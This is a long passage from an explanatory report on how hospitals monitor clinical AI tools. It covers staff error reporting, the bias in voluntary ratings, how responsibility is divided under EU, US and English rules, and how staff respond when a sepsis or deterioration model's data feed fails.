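Radiologists should find reporting easier than ward nurses do, since they usually work at one screen with the image and the AI result in front of them. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists, ten in Europe and six in the US, between April and June 2024 for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*. They had sought people with experience of AI or an interest in it, but ten of the 16 were not monitoring any AI, largely because many of their projects were still in early validation. Much of what the radiologists described was how they had first evaluated a tool and how they might keep checking it.

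The most common method was to manually compare the AI's results on past cases with the radiologists' reports. This is simple but slow. One department made it easier by having radiologists add a standard code to each chest X-ray report. Only one radiologist, in the US, described using software to extract the diagnoses from reports. Others doubted that such software was accurate enough, and one pointed out that it would add a second source of error to the one they were trying to measure.

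Some departments let users flag interesting or incorrect cases. Users could upload an anonymised scan for the vendor, save the case to a folder in the image archive, or scan a QR code that opened a structured form. The forms went to local AI leads, who had time in their job plans to review them. The leads told other users what might be causing the errors and passed the cases to the vendor. Two radiologists also used surveys, which included referring doctors and patients. Where a tool measured anatomy, staff corrected its measurements, and the corrections were discussed at governance meetings.

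Lack of time was the most common complaint. One radiologist had done the work voluntarily, without pay or recognised hours. Another said the vendor had offered no suggestions for monitoring and no way to send feedback.

Several participants had doubts about the simplest tool, a button to agree or disagree with the AI. One said that some people regard the button as monitoring, but "that's not monitoring, that's alert reporting", because only some users click and they tend to click on errors. Another thought that asking for a click on every case defeated the purpose of a tool sold as a way to save radiologists work. It is hard to meet both objections, because making the click compulsory would reduce the reporting bias but add to the workload, and busy users might simply click "agree".

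Sixteen participants are too few to show how common any of this is. The researchers had invited 36 people, and the interviewer, who worked for a radiology AI company at the time, knew nine of those who took part. But the main finding is consistent with a 2022 survey that Chow and colleagues cite, in which 58.4% of 185 respondents were not comparing the AI's diagnostic accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis. The interviews predate much of the recent growth in hospital AI, so more departments may be monitoring now.

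### What staff should report

One American radiologist told Chow and colleagues that the field first needs to define an AI adverse event and then needs a way to report it to the vendor. Staff have an established process for reporting drug reactions, but nobody had told the radiologists in the study which AI errors to report or to whom.

A definition of reportable errors that covered only harm would leave out the wrist error that the radiologist caught in time, but including every wrong output would be unworkable. The sepsis model at Michigan gave 163 false alerts per 1,000 visits when it was working as expected. At that rate, a hospital with 100 visits a day would receive about 16 reports a day of false alerts it already expected.

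Under a more practical rule, staff would report any AI output that harmed a patient or nearly did, and any that a correctly working tool could not have produced, such as a lactate result for a patient who had no lactate test. Routine accuracy checks would count the ordinary false alerts. The reporting rule could miss a fault that consists of many ordinary-looking errors in one group of patients, so staff should also be free to report a pattern, even if they can't prove it and no single case seems serious.

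### Ratings at the point of review

PACS-AI is an open-source platform for running imaging AI, installed at six Canadian hospitals. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform*, published in September 2026, describes how it collects clinicians' feedback at the Montreal Heart Institute. Clinicians see the AI's result in a familiar type of image viewer and can rate it there. A negative rating opens a short questionnaire with a fixed list of reasons. The dashboard plots the share of ratings that are positive against a threshold the hospital sets. If that share crosses the threshold, staff re-examine the model.

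The fixed reasons are probably the most useful part, because the approval rate alone would give a slow result the same weight as a missed disease. Of 140 negative ratings over 13 weeks, 41 were for a missed finding that mattered clinically, 33 for a measurement the clinician disagreed with, 24 for unclear or wordy text, 19 for the wrong image series or side of the body, 14 for slowness, and nine for other reasons. A doctor needs to look at the missed findings, while the informatics team can investigate the wrong series and the delays.

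The paper argues that free text can't support recalibration or fairness monitoring, and that feedback needs typed fields tied to a model version. That is true for counting faults, but a fixed list contains only the faults its designers thought of, so the form also needs a text box for new ones.

The platform can record some faults without clinicians having to rate anything, because its worklist shows the reason whenever a model doesn't run. In about six and a half weeks in summer 2026, 92 of 607 jobs failed, in each case because the study contained no images of the type the models needed. To get this figure from clinicians, the hospital would have needed them to notice and report all 92 missing results.

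### How voluntary ratings misstate an error rate

The Montreal ratings covered 14.9% of the AI reports. If each of the 638 ratings was for a different report, there were about 4,280 reports, of which about 3,640 had no rating. The error rate can be estimated if every negative rating marks a real error and every positive one a correct result. If clinicians rated every error they received, the 140 negative ratings give an error rate of 3.3%. If they rated reports at random, it was about 22%. If every unrated report was wrong, it was 88%. The ratings alone can't rule out even the last figure, though it is absurd. According to the paper, clinicians review flagged and discordant cases more often than others.

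The trend is still readable if the bias is steady, but the bias can change. These invented figures illustrate this for a tool that produces 1,000 reports a month.

| | First month | Sixth month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports with an error | 50 | 100 |
| Share of wrong reports that staff rate | 60% | 20% |
| Share of correct reports that staff rate | 10% | 10% |
| Negative ratings | 30 | 20 |
| Positive ratings | 95 | 90 |
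| Approval rate | 76% | 82% |

The tool's error rate has doubled, yet its approval rate has risen because staff have grown tired of reporting errors. An approval threshold of 75% would not trigger an alert in either month. In Montreal, weekly approval rose over the 13 weeks, perhaps because the models improved or because clinicians rated fewer of the errors.

To estimate the error rate, a hospital needs cases that no user has chosen. A computer could pick 100 reports a month at random for a clinician to check, which would take five hours at three minutes a report. If the clinician found five errors, the 95% confidence interval would be about 2% to 11%, and after three such months it would narrow to about 3% to 8%. The mirrored wrist, which affects one patient in 1,000, would appear in these samples only about once in ten months, so hospitals also need voluntary error reports to discover rare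 faults.

### Five ways to collect observations

The methods hospitals use differ in how much work they require from staff and which cases they miss. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Method | Effort | Cases it tends to miss | Best use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agree/disagree button | One click per case | Correct results, which users have little reason to rate | Noticing a sudden cluster of complaints |
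| Support ticket | Several minutes, outside the clinical software | Errors that staff can work around | Faults that stop someone's work |
| QR code and short form | A minute or two, and a phone | Cases seen during a busy spell | Unusual cases, for a named AI lead to review |
| Hospital incident system | Ten minutes or more | Near misses, and errors that did no harm | Harm or serious risk that needs an investigation |
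| Edits captured passively | None beyond normal work | Errors that staff accept unchanged | Outlines, measurements and draft notes |

Passive capture suits busy clinicians because it adds no work. PACS-AI logs each correction to an AI-drawn outline with the version of the model that drew it. Its developers consider these corrections more informative than a record of agreement or disagreement. A correction shows where the outline was wrong and by how much. An unedited outline is harder to interpret, because the clinician may have checked it carefully or not at all. With draft notes, edits are also hard to interpret, because many doctors rewrite correct sentences in their own style.

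Slower methods, such as tickets and incident reports, can explain what the clinician was doing and why the output seemed wrong, which a click can't. But a ticket's value depends on someone reading it alongside the others, as Mayo's experience with failed artery outlines showed. A QR form opened on a personal phone can't attach the scan or the software version, so the user must type in a case number, and the hospital has to keep patients' details off the phone.

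Error reports for text tools also need to include the instruction that produced the text. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes a health system where clinicians write their own reusable tasks for a language model that searches patients' records. Staff ran 752 of these tasks a total of 15,322 times. That is an average of about 20 runs each, too few for a control chart to reveal a fault. Only two tasks completed the central review for use across the organisation. The paper recommends letting users report errors at the point of use, keeping full logs, and reviewing each task more thoroughly as more people use it.

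None of the five methods can collect an error that nobody noticed, which is a serious gap because clinicians often accept plausible but wrong advice. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) argues that user complaints and serious incidents are unlikely to be enough on their own to monitor generative AI. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 AI coaching conversations, warns that occasional clinician review is likely to miss important kinds of failure, and that reviewing every message is impractical and leads to mistakes through fatigue.

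### Why reporters need to hear back

A radiologist told Chow and colleagues that the more he told users about what happened to their feedback, the more they gave, and that without this "it just fades off". This is one person's experience, but it makes sense. A nurse who reports the strange lactate result and hears nothing can't tell whether she prevented an error or wasted five minutes. Next time, with six patients waiting, she has good reason not to report. Her silence would also make the tool look better, as in the invented ratings.

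The reply can be short:

> You reported a lactate result that didn't match your patient. Two samples had the wrong labels, so the result in your patient's chart belonged to a patient in the next bay. We have corrected both charts and told both doctors. The sepsis model was working correctly.

This reply is worth sending even though the AI wasn't at fault. The nurse learns from it that her suspicion was sound and that the danger came from the labelling, which no graph of the model would have shown. If she had been mistaken because a colleague took blood at midnight, she would learn something about the score, and the informatics team would learn that showing the sample time next to the result would have prevented the confusion.

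A reply also lets staff judge whether reporting changes anything. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* suggests looking for concrete changes made after reviewers found problems, such as new thresholds or different AI responses, and argues that a system without such changes will not improve. A dashboard could show how many staff reports are open, how long reporters wait for a first reply, and what the hospital changed as a result.

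Fear can also stop staff from reporting problems. According to TechTarget (2026), the patient safety organisation ECRI attributes underreporting of safety events to overly complex reporting systems and to workplaces where staff don't feel safe raising concerns. AI complicates the second problem because a doctor who followed a wrong score can't report it without also reporting her own decision. If the hospital treats such reports mainly as evidence against the clinician, staff will report the errors they caught but seldom the more dangerous ones that misled them. Healthcare Innovation's *AI for Diagnostics Tops ECRI’s Patient Safety Challenge List* reports that ECRI advises encouraging staff to speak up about AI problems and investigating the concerns they raise.

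### Clinicians' part after launch

Developers usually consult clinicians while they design and test a clinical decision support tool, but there is much less published guidance on what clinicians should do once it is running. *Healthcare practitioner involvement in data-driven clinical decision support development and evaluation* (Evans, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 frameworks for developing, evaluating or reporting on such tools. Nine made no recommendations about clinicians. Only three made any recommendations about surveillance after launch, and none suggested involving clinicians in it.

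Their review covers guidance up to September 2024, not hospital practice. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review closer to practice, covering 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight afterwards. The title overstates this finding, because researchers often write up a deployment soon after launch and may leave out arrangements that exist. The studies are therefore better evidence of a gap in reporting than of a lack of oversight. Still, Dr Luckraj, a former medical chief of Healthdirect Australia, described much the same pattern to Pulse+IT, saying that organisations invest in validation before launch "and then move on".

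*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes an NHS trust that studied cases where clinicians disagreed with its fracture detection tool during deployment. The trust drew on those cases, and on other problems from live projects, to write a checklist for later AI tools. Nursing and radiology staff were among those who refined it. The trust has since used the checklist in its other projects, which shows that it is practical but not that it prevents errors.

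Evans and colleagues suggest building feedback into the tools so that clinicians can raise safety concerns, in addition to the usual surveillance. They also warn that this would add to existing reporting schemes and could overload people. BMJ Future Health (2026) points out that the clinicians who must check AI outputs are already at the limits of their time and attention. A hospital that also wants their help with monitoring could ask a few clinicians to do the sampling and case review in paid hours, and everyone else only to flag what looks wrong.

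Some faults will be too rare for one hospital to recognise. In August 2026, ECRI added a channel for AI errors to its Problem Reporting Network, a free and confidential service that has collected reports about medical devices since 1972. Staff can report a suspected error, incorrect output or unsafe behaviour, even if someone caught it before it reached a patient. ECRI's clinical and engineering experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a wider risk, they issue a hazard report to hospitals, manufacturers and regulators. Reporting to ECRI doesn't replace any report that the law requires.

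ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. These are percentages of respondents, not error rates, and the sample is too small and specialised to represent US hospitals. Even so, the 35% who were unsure is striking because staff would normally report AI errors to people in these roles.

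The new channel can't provide error rates, because nobody knows how many outputs the reports come from or how many errors go unreported. It can help investigators connect cases from different hospitals. If three hospitals each see one mirrored wrist image, each may assume the scanner operator made a mistake. But if all three reports name the same tool and software version, an investigator who reads them together has good reason to suspect the software.

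## How responsibility is divided between clinicians, hospitals and vendors

If an investigator traces mirrored wrist images to one version of an imaging tool, people will probably argue about who was responsible. A manager may want to know who should have been checking the tool, while a patient's lawyer wants to know who will pay. The two answers may differ, but a hospital that has settled only one question can easily think it has settled both.

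### Task, authority, answerability and damages

Being responsible for an AI tool can mean having to check it, having the authority to stop it, having to answer for what happened, or having to pay damages. Suppose a sepsis model stops receiving laboratory results at 2 a.m. The on-call informatics analyst, who monitors the data feed, sees the fault within minutes. Only the chair of the governance committee can switch the model off, and he is asleep. In the morning, the clinical lead has to explain to the medical director why nurses worked from unreliable scores for five hours. If the fault harmed a patient, the hospital's insurer may pay and then try to recover the money from the vendor.

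The most dangerous gap here is between task and authority, because the scores stay on nurses' screens while the analyst looks for someone with the authority to hide them. The hospital could let the analyst on duty hide a score without approval, since a hidden score is easy to restore. A gap between authority and accountability causes harm more slowly. Committee members who can keep a tool running but never have to explain its errors have little reason to read its reports closely.

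Legal liability for damages doesn't always match other kinds of responsibility. A court may order a hospital to pay for a fault that nobody there could have prevented, and a doctor may owe a family an honest explanation without owing them money. A dashboard can show who checks the AI tool, who can stop it and who must answer for it, but it can't settle who pays. Its records will matter in any dispute because lawyers will ask when the hospital first had evidence of the fault.

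### What each party knows

The vendor knows how the model works and when it last changed. The hospital knows what happened to its patients, and it knows, or can find out, when its laboratory adopts a new code. An outside vendor could not have known about Mayo's new troponin code unless somebody told it. The clinician knows the patient in front of her.

The vendor may also depend on another company. Khan and Saeed (2026) point out in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* that many medical tools run on a general-purpose model whose developer can retrain it, so a tool's clinical behaviour can change without any action by the vendor or the hospital. They add that a vendor may have no contractual way to get the documentation it needs from that developer, particularly one outside the EU.

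A contract can require the vendor to notify the hospital of changes to its product, and the hospital to send the vendor data on outcomes. Assigning tasks by what each party knows today is therefore too simple, because some gaps in their knowledge result from choices about what to share.

### Where the main monitoring duty should fall

The best argument for giving the vendor the main responsibility is scale. If 100 hospitals run the same version of a tool and each spends 20 hours tracing the same fault, they spend 2,000 hours on work the vendor could do once. A vendor can also find rarer faults. An error that affects one patient in 10,000 would occur about four times a year at a hospital with 100 visits a day, but about once a day across 100 such hospitals. The main objection is that a vendor can analyse only the data hospitals send it, and it has a commercial reason not to search too thoroughly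 for faults in its own product.

The case for making hospitals responsible for monitoring is that they can connect a tool's scores with what later happened to patients, and can stop using the tool. Patients may also expect the hospital to have checked that the tool is safe. Sujan, White and colleagues (2022), in *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, interviewed 26 patients, hospital staff, developers and regulators about AI-based infusion pumps. Some patients and staff assumed that a technology in use must be safe, and one patient described an unspoken trust in anything the NHS approves. Only four of the 26 were patients, but the assumption is natural, and the hospital is best placed to make it true. The main objection is that many hospitals have no one who can do the work. Wealthy hospitals would monitor a product well, while poor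 ones using the same product would hardly monitor it at all.

The vendor and hospital could instead share the duty with an independent party. Leeds Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust's *Insights from the FAMOS deployment at Leeds* argues for this because user feedback and incident reports often miss slow declines in performance, and because one platform can monitor tools from several vendors. The main objection is that each of the three parties may assume another is watching. The monitoring company also has a commercial interest in the arrangement. Its chief executive wrote the Leeds article, which states that one site showed higher automation bias, although the published FAMOS study could not establish this.

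On balance, the hospital should have the main responsibility, because it can see harm to its patients and stop the tool. But the vendor should do the tasks that no hospital can, such as giving notice of changes, looking for faults across all its customers, and warning the others when one finds a problem. An independent monitor makes most sense where a hospital has no analyst, or where the hospital and vendor disagree about who was at fault when something went wrong. Small hospitals could also share an analyst, which would address much of the objection about cost.

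### Faults that the display did not show

A clinician can fairly be held responsible for an error if she could have recognised it and acted on it. Sujan and colleagues based their interviews on three insulin pumps with different degrees of automation, which are good test cases for this. With the manual pump, a nurse checks about 70 pieces of information, programs the pump and starts it. The automated pump checks barcodes and starts without a final human confirmation. It prompts the nurse only if something already on the system, such as a steroid prescription, suggests that the standard programme may not work. The autonomous pump chooses the protocol itself and adjusts the dose as the patient's blood sugar changes.

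Suppose a patient takes steroids, which raise blood sugar, but the system has no record of them. The automated pump gives too little insulin and never prompts the nurse. It would be unfair to blame her for the missing prompt, since she had no reason to expect one. But if she then saw several very high blood sugar results and did nothing, she should be held responsible.

Holding clinicians responsible only for what they could see need not make them check less. The rule covers everything a clinician could see, including the patient, so a reassuring screen is no excuse. It does protect her from blame for a failed data feed hidden by a normal-looking score.

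The EU's AI Act places part of the responsibility on the vendor. Under Article 14, as quoted by Mishcon de Reya, a vendor must supply a high-risk tool in a form that lets the people overseeing it detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". According to the text at activemind.legal, they must also be able to disregard or override an output and stop the tool safely. If a display gives no sign that an input has failed, it is therefore better to examine the vendor's design before the nurse's conduct.

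Article 14 also requires vendors to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. The experiment with AI-trained doctors in Pakistan suggests that awareness doesn't change behaviour, and if so, this requirement is a weak protection. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on vendors doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Vendors can add on-screen warnings, for example, but they don't control how many patients each nurse has. EU data protection law restricts some decisions that a computer makes alone, and Khan and Saeed argue that a clinician's formal involvement may not satisfy that law if she routinely defers to the AI.

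Responsibility can be judged fairly only if someone can establish what was on the screen. The hospital should therefore store the score, any warning shown beside it and the software version in use at the time. Otherwise, a clinician who saw no warning may be unable to prove it.

### The EU AI Act in December 2026

Most of the AI Act's duties for hospital AI do not apply yet. An amending regulation signed in July 2026 and published on EUR-Lex postponed several of them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for the duties on high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices. The start date is 2 December 2027 for a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes tools that assess emergency calls or prioritise ambulances.

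| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | Date for AI medical devices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14, human oversight | Vendor, through the design | Overseers can understand, override and stop the tool | 2 August 2028 |
| 26, use | Hospital | Trained overseers with authority, monitoring, suspension of a risky tool, and logs | 2 August 2028 |
| 72, monitoring after launch | Vendor | Collection and analysis of performance data throughout the tool's life | Formally 2 August 2026, in practice probably 2 August 2028 |
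| 73, serious incidents | Vendor, or the hospital if it can't reach the vendor | Reports to national authorities | Formally 2 August 2026, in practice probably 2 August 2028 |

The amendment did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the date as 2 August 2026. But both articles cover only high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The vendor of a sepsis model therefore probably cannot breach either article until those rules take effect. Until 2028, manufacturers' main EU duties to monitor AI devices and report harm come from the Medical Device Regulation, which already applies.

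Hospitals already have one duty under the AI Act, which is to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. The amended text does not require them to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

The European Commission's *Article 26* comes close to requiring that the people who monitor an AI tool have the authority to act on what they find. A hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think that a tool presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend the tool and inform the vendor and the authorities without undue delay. If an analyst could see a fault but couldn't get anyone to act on it, that would be evidence that the hospital had not met this standard.

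Hospitals must also keep a tool's automatic logs for at least six months, but only those under their control. A vendor that runs the tool on its own servers may hold the logs, so the hospital would need a contract to get them. Six months may be too short for a thorough investigation, as England's experience with hospital mortality alerts suggests.

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires vendors to follow a written monitoring plan. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the plan by 2 September 2027, and the amending regulation describes the template as voluntary. The plan is part of the technical documentation that vendors prepare to show regulators they comply, so a hospital that wants to read it should ask for it before signing a contract.

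The European Commission's *Article 73* requires vendors to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. For medical devices, the article covers only breaches of fundamental rights, such as discrimination against a group of patients, so a death that follows a missed sepsis alert would fall under the Medical Device Regulation instead. The article also requires vendors to tell the authorities before altering a system in ways that could hide the cause of an incident. That rule makes sense for any fault, since a well-meant fix can destroy the evidence.

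The Commission published draft guidance on these reports in September 2025. According to Latham & Watkins, the draft treats an indirect link between the AI and the harm as enough to require a report, and gives a wrong medical analysis as an example. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) notes that a hospital would take over the vendor's reporting duties if the vendor did not respond within 24 hours. A hospital would therefore need to record the date and hour it contacted the vendor.

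A vendor that lawfully sold a type and model of medical device before 2 August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Vendors and hospitals must still comply by 2 August 2030 if the tool is intended for use by public authorities, which may include many public hospitals. The version number on a dashboard could therefore help establish which legal duties apply, as well as explain a change in scores.

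The Commission can also limit the Act's requirements for medical devices under Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where existing device law gives equal protection. This could reduce vendors' duties on human oversight, but not hospitals' duties under Article 26.

The law can also treat a hospital as a vendor. Khan and Saeed give an invented example of one language model with two uses. It probably isn't a medical device when it drafts letters for clinicians to review. If a hospital sets it up to assess patients' symptoms and decide who needs care first, it probably is one, and the hospital takes on the maker's duties because it gave the model a medical purpose. By the same reasoning, they would not count a monitoring dashboard of aggregate figures as a device, but software that marks an individual patient's result as unreliable comes closer to being one.

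### United States rules and guidance

In the US, regulators place most of the duties after launch on vendors, while voluntary guidance gives hospitals a larger role. Under the FDA's reporting rules, a manufacturer normally has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. A hospital has 10 working days to report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer, or a serious injury to the manufacturer. It doesn't have to report malfunctions that harmed nobody, which include many of the faults a good dashboard would reveal.

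These rules apply only to medical devices. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from that category, provided that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA issued more permissive guidance on such software in January 2026. A hospital therefore can't assume that the FDA receives reports about every tool it uses.

The FDA's recent policy on performance after launch relies more on encouragement than on new duties. Manufacturers can submit a predetermined change control plan describing future changes to a model and how they will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, they can make those changes without a new application each time. Khan and Saeed cite a study of machine-learning devices authorised in 2024 that found limited use of these plans. In January 2025, draft FDA guidance recommended that manufacturers describe how they would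 monitor performance. That September, the agency asked for public comments on how to measure performance in real use, but this request did not oblige anyone to monitor it.

Since January 2025, a separate federal transparency rule has required developers of certified electronic record systems to give users information about the predictive tools they supply, including each tool's purpose, known limits, test results and update schedule. In December 2025, the health department proposed removing these requirements, so hospitals would do better to require the same information in their contracts than to depend on the rule.

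The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published guidance in September 2025. It recommends that hospitals monitor the quality of their AI tools continuously, with more attention to riskier tools, and report safety events confidentially so that others can learn from them. The guidance is voluntary and lets each hospital set its own thresholds. In practice, it is useful to a clinical lead, who can cite it when asking for an analyst's time.

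### Where the 9% figure comes from

Dolin and colleagues cite the widely repeated claim that only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools have a surveillance plan. The claim appears to come from *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024), which examined public FDA summaries for 692 devices and found that about 62 of them (9.0%) included a prospective study for surveillance after launch.

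This claim is narrower than the popular version. A prospective study collects new data according to a design set in advance, so a vendor could have a monitoring plan without one. A vendor could also have a plan that the public summary leaves out. The figure measures only what the summaries disclosed, so the share of vendors who monitor their tools could be much higher. Buyers can still take it as a sign that they usually can't learn about a vendor's monitoring from the public summary and will have to ask.

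### England's paired safety standards

England has separate clinical safety standards for the makers of health software (DCB0129) and the organisations that use it (DCB0160). Both are mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. Each side must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in managing risk. Each must also keep a hazard log, which lists the ways the software could harm patients and the controls against each one. Both must then write a safety case explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. The hospital builds on the maker's safety case and adds the hazards of its own setting.

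For a sepsis model, the maker's and the hospital's hazard logs might both include the hazard that an update lowers patients' scores. The maker would test the update and notify the hospital of it, and the hospital would count alerts every week and recheck its alert threshold. This division is better than a general statement that everyone is responsible for safety, because each side has to write down what it will do and have a clinician take responsibility for it.

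The standards cover health software in general, so they don't specify how often to measure a model's accuracy or how large a drop should trigger action. A hospital could have a complete hazard log that lists "monitor performance" as a control, even though nobody is assigned to do it. Linking each control to a dashboard graph and a named person would make that gap obvious.

### An unannounced update

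An invented case can show how the duties fit together. A hospital with 100 visits a day uses a sepsis model that performs as Epic's did at Michigan. In an average week, the model raises about 132 alerts and catches 17 of 29 patients with sepsis. The vendor then installs a new version without telling anyone. The new version ranks patients slightly better but gives lower scores, and the hospital's alert threshold doesn't change. Over the next week, the model raises 79 alerts and catches 12 of 29 patients with sepsis.

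Five more patients a week than before have sepsis without an alert. The nurses are unlikely to notice, since each of them gets few alerts. The alerts they do get are correct slightly more often, with positive predictive value up from 13% to 15%. The vendor's own tests show an improvement.

The informatics team can see the drop in alerts after the update on a weekly control chart, where the normal range is about 101 to 163. A daily chart would probably miss it on any given day, because the count would fall from about 19 to 11 and the lower limit would be about 7. But the weekly chart can't show the cause. If every score is stored with the model's version number, an analyst can match the drop to the update in minutes. Without version numbers, the analyst has to rule out a broken laboratory feed, a change in the patients and a quiet week. If that takes a fortnight, the model will miss about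 ten more patients than it would have before the update.

The clinical lead then has to choose between lowering the threshold, returning to the old version and pausing the tool. This decision works best if staff have rehearsed it. Khan and Saeed's invented example of a retrained model includes a return to the last validated version, which is possible only if the vendor has kept that version available.

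| Step | Who does it | Contract term needed | Dashboard field needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detect | Informatics team, from the weekly alert count | Notice of every change 30 days ahead, or at once for an urgent fix, including changes to another company's model | Software version on every score, with change notices marked on the graphs |
| Investigate | Informatics team and vendor; clinical lead reads the missed cases | Access to logs and to both versions; a vendor reply within one working day | Inputs, score, threshold and version for each case |
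| Decide | Clinical lead, or a named deputy at night | The right to pause the tool or return to the old version without penalty | Named owner, deputy and current status |
| Inform | Clinical lead tells the wards and the vendor; vendor tells its other customers | A duty on the vendor to warn other hospitals | Who received each message, and when |
| Report | Hospital's patient safety lead and the vendor, each to the authorities that apply | Agreement on who files each report; no limits on speaking to regulators | When the hospital first knew, and the deadline for each report |

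The notice period matters most, because it could prevent the problem. With 30 days' warning, the hospital could run the new version silently beside the old one, see that alerts would fall by 40%, and set a new threshold before the switch. Vendors may reasonably object that 30 days is too long to wait for a security fix, so the table makes an exception. Notice should cover even minor changes, though vendors might object to this too, because a vendor may not know the hospital's threshold, which it would need to judge whether a change is minor.

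EU law doesn't provide most of these terms. The amended AI Act requires a written agreement between a vendor and the companies that supply parts of its tool, such as a language model, but that agreement is meant to help the vendor comply, and the hospital isn't a party to it. Khan and Saeed therefore recommend using procurement as the main checkpoint, with a written agreement on who monitors, who reports and how the vendor gives notice of updates. They derived their framework from legal analysis and haven't tested it in hospitals. The basic point is still sound because a hospital has much more bargaining power before it signs a contract than after a fault.

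The hospital and the vendor each need data from the other. Without patient outcomes, the vendor can't tell whether an update has made its model miss more cases, and it may reasonably refuse to take responsibility for accuracy it can't measure. The hospital could send weekly counts of alerts, sepsis cases and missed cases for each version of the model, much as the trusts in the FAMOS study shared only summary figures. It would then share individual patients' records only when an investigation required them.

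If a patient dies and the AI system gave no alert, the family may sue the hospital, the vendor or both. In the EU, the new Product Liability Directive covers products that enter the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and can make the manufacturer liable for a defective update under its control, even if the manufacturer wasn't negligent. The family would still have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the death, although courts can ease the burden of proof in technically complex cases. A contract can divide the cost between vendor and hospital, but it can't remove the family's right to claim from the manufacturer.

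The hospital's own liability would depend partly on its dashboard. If the chart showed the fall in alerts on the first Monday and nobody opened it for a month, the family's lawyers would have good evidence of negligence. A hospital would be unwise to avoid collecting such evidence for fear of liability, because regulators and accreditors increasingly expect hospitals to monitor their AI, and a hospital with no chart would have to explain why.

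## Acting on a warning and testing the response

When a monitoring warning arrives, staff have to decide whether they can keep using the AI tool, often before anyone knows what is wrong with it. The decision is hardest at night, when the people who understand the tool are at home.

### A laboratory feed stops at 2:10 a.m.

Suppose a hospital with 300 inpatients uses a deterioration score. Every 15 minutes, the score estimates from vital signs and laboratory results how likely each patient is to need intensive care soon. At 2:10 on a Saturday morning, the score stops receiving new laboratory results. The software treats a missing result as normal, so a patient whose latest blood test is alarming can get a reassuring score. No data scientist will be in until 8:00 on Monday, but an informatics analyst is on call at home.

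At this time of night, the score usually receives about 24 results an hour. If they arrive at random, about six half-hours in a million would have none, so the hospital can safely set the warning to appear after 30 minutes without a result. A smaller hospital that expects four results in that half-hour would have none about one night in 55, so it would need to wait longer before warning staff.

At 2:40 the system phones the analyst. She acknowledges the warning, which stops the calls but leaves the warning open. If she hadn't answered within five minutes, the system would have called her deputy, then the night manager. The screen needs to show what failed, when, and who has taken charge.

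She then checks the data feed, because broken connections are common and often quick to fix. Faust and colleagues list 14 errors that affected Control Tower, Mayo Clinic's palliative care model, between 2019 and 2023. Most were technical breakdowns, such as a nightly database update that overran and an unannounced server restart. The list is a convenience sample from staff emails, so it can't give exact proportions. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* notes that correcting technical errors can sometimes restore a model's performance.

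For this check, the screen should show when each input last arrived, alongside recent software changes and planned maintenance. Here, the vital signs are current, but the laboratory results end at 2:10. If another tool lost the same results at the same time, the fault is probably in the shared connection.

Technical checks sometimes fail to find the cause of a warning. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert for patients without the right isolation precautions. The number of alerts rose sharply in April 2023, around the time the hospital ended universal masking, and one location produced most of the overrides. Technical staff found no logical errors or recent changes, but interviews with non-technical staff revealed several causes that the dashboard could not show. A monitoring page should therefore name someone on the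 wards whom the analyst can ask.

The analyst now knows what is missing, but not how much it affects the score. The hospital should have settled this in advance. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate thresholds for issuing a warning and for stopping a tool. Mayo used a yellow message to tell clinicians to use their discretion when scores were out of date, for instance a day old. It used a red message to tell them not to use the tool at all, for instance when an input was completely missing.

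This hospital's rule is to hide the deterioration score after 45 minutes without laboratory results. The reason shown on the screen is that the scores may be too low. This can delay treatment, whereas a score that is too high sends a nurse to a patient who is fine. At 2:55 the analyst hides the scores. If nobody had acknowledged the warning by then, the software would have hidden them and notified the wards.

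### Watch, restrict, pause, go back or retire

Hiding the score is one of five things the hospital could do.

| Choice | When it fits | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watch | The change is small and may be chance | A real fault continues |
| Restrict | The fault affects a group that staff can identify, such as scans from one machine | Staff forget which patients are excluded |
| Pause | Outputs may mislead, and nobody can tell which ones | Staff lose help they depend on |
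| Return to an earlier version | The fault began with an update | The old version may not work with current data |
| Retire | Repair isn't worth the cost, or a better tool exists | Nobody takes over what the tool did |

Restricting the score to some patients would be better than hiding it for everyone, but the software can't tell which patients have new results. An earlier version would also fail because it would need the same laboratory results.

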